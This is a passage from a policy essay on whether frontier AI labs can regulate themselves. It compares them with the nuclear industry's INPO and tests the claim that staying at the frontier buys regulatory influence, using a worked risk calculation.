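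INPO also kept its ratings confidential, which encouraged frankness but meant the public could not judge them. That was tolerable when a federal inspector could visit the same plant and close it. Labs could copy INPO's inspections without a new law, subject to antitrust limits, but they could not create a regulator like the one nuclear companies feared would step in if the inspections failed. INPO, the more successful of these two attempts at self-regulation, relied on the kind of authority that the labs are asking Congress to establish.

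### A seat at the table

Some defenders of safety-minded labs argue that officials listen to the companies that build the most capable systems, so a lab that restrains itself too much would fall behind the frontier and lose its influence over how governments regulate AI. If they are right, a lab may have to give up some restraint to keep lobbying effectively.

Amodei makes a related claim, that restraint spreads. He thinks a company puts pressure on its rivals by showing that safety and commercial success are compatible. That works for precautions that do little harm to a lab's business. But a lab that lost its lead by taking a precaution would show its rivals the opposite, so his claim offers no guidance on whether to take such precautions.

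The evidence is mixed on whether officials listen mainly to people who run frontier labs. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, neither of whom ran an AI company, testified alongside Amodei before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Three advocacy groups that did not build frontier models sponsored SB 1047. But a small company's letter probably would not have changed that bill as much as Anthropic's did.

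A lab would also be expected to lose access when it falls behind and keep it while it leads. Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports this. The company's models were among the best in the world when the government told its agencies to stop using them, so capability did not guarantee access. But seven months later the company signed the White House accord alongside the president. A less important company might have remained excluded. No leading lab has yet held back long enough to fall well behind, so nobody has seen how much influence such a lab would keep.

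The claim also implies that the lab will use its influence to get stronger rules than would otherwise pass. Critics say that Anthropic failed to do this with SB 1047 and did not push for a coordinated pause. Some argue that what a lab must do to stay at the frontier makes its influence useless. In their view, investors and cloud companies will provide the enormous sums needed to train a leading model only to a lab that puts profit first. Such a lab would not let its policy staff ask for rules that would seriously reduce its profits, and the staff would learn not to suggest them.

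The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of that criticism. Anthropic asked for the government to be able to block its releases, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, although both depended on investors. But a request places no burden on a company until legislators act on it. A better test would be whether a lab kept supporting a strict bill that was about to pass and would delay its next model.

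The larger problem with the argument is that a lab can use it to justify building the next model whatever officials do. If officials take the lab's advice, the lab can say that staying at the frontier has worked, and if they ignore it, the lab can say that it needs to become more important.

Estimating the value of a lab's influence would at least limit how much risk the lab could use it to excuse. In the running example, a strong rule with 80 percent coverage removes 0.64 percentage points of risk. Suppose that by staying at the frontier a lab raises the chance of that rule by 5 percentage points, which would be a lot for one company. Its influence then reduces expected risk by 0.032 points. That could justify conduct that adds less than 0.032 points, but not the 0.25 points the lab contributed before it took any precautions.

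A lab can also count the same influence more than once. Suppose it weakens a safeguard three times in three years, adding 0.02 points of risk each time, and defends each decision by pointing to the 0.032 points of risk that its influence could remove. Each decision passes the test on its own, but together they add 0.06 points, nearly twice what the influence could remove. To avoid this, the lab would have to keep a running total of the risks it had taken for the sake of its influence, and say in advance which laws it expected in return and by when.
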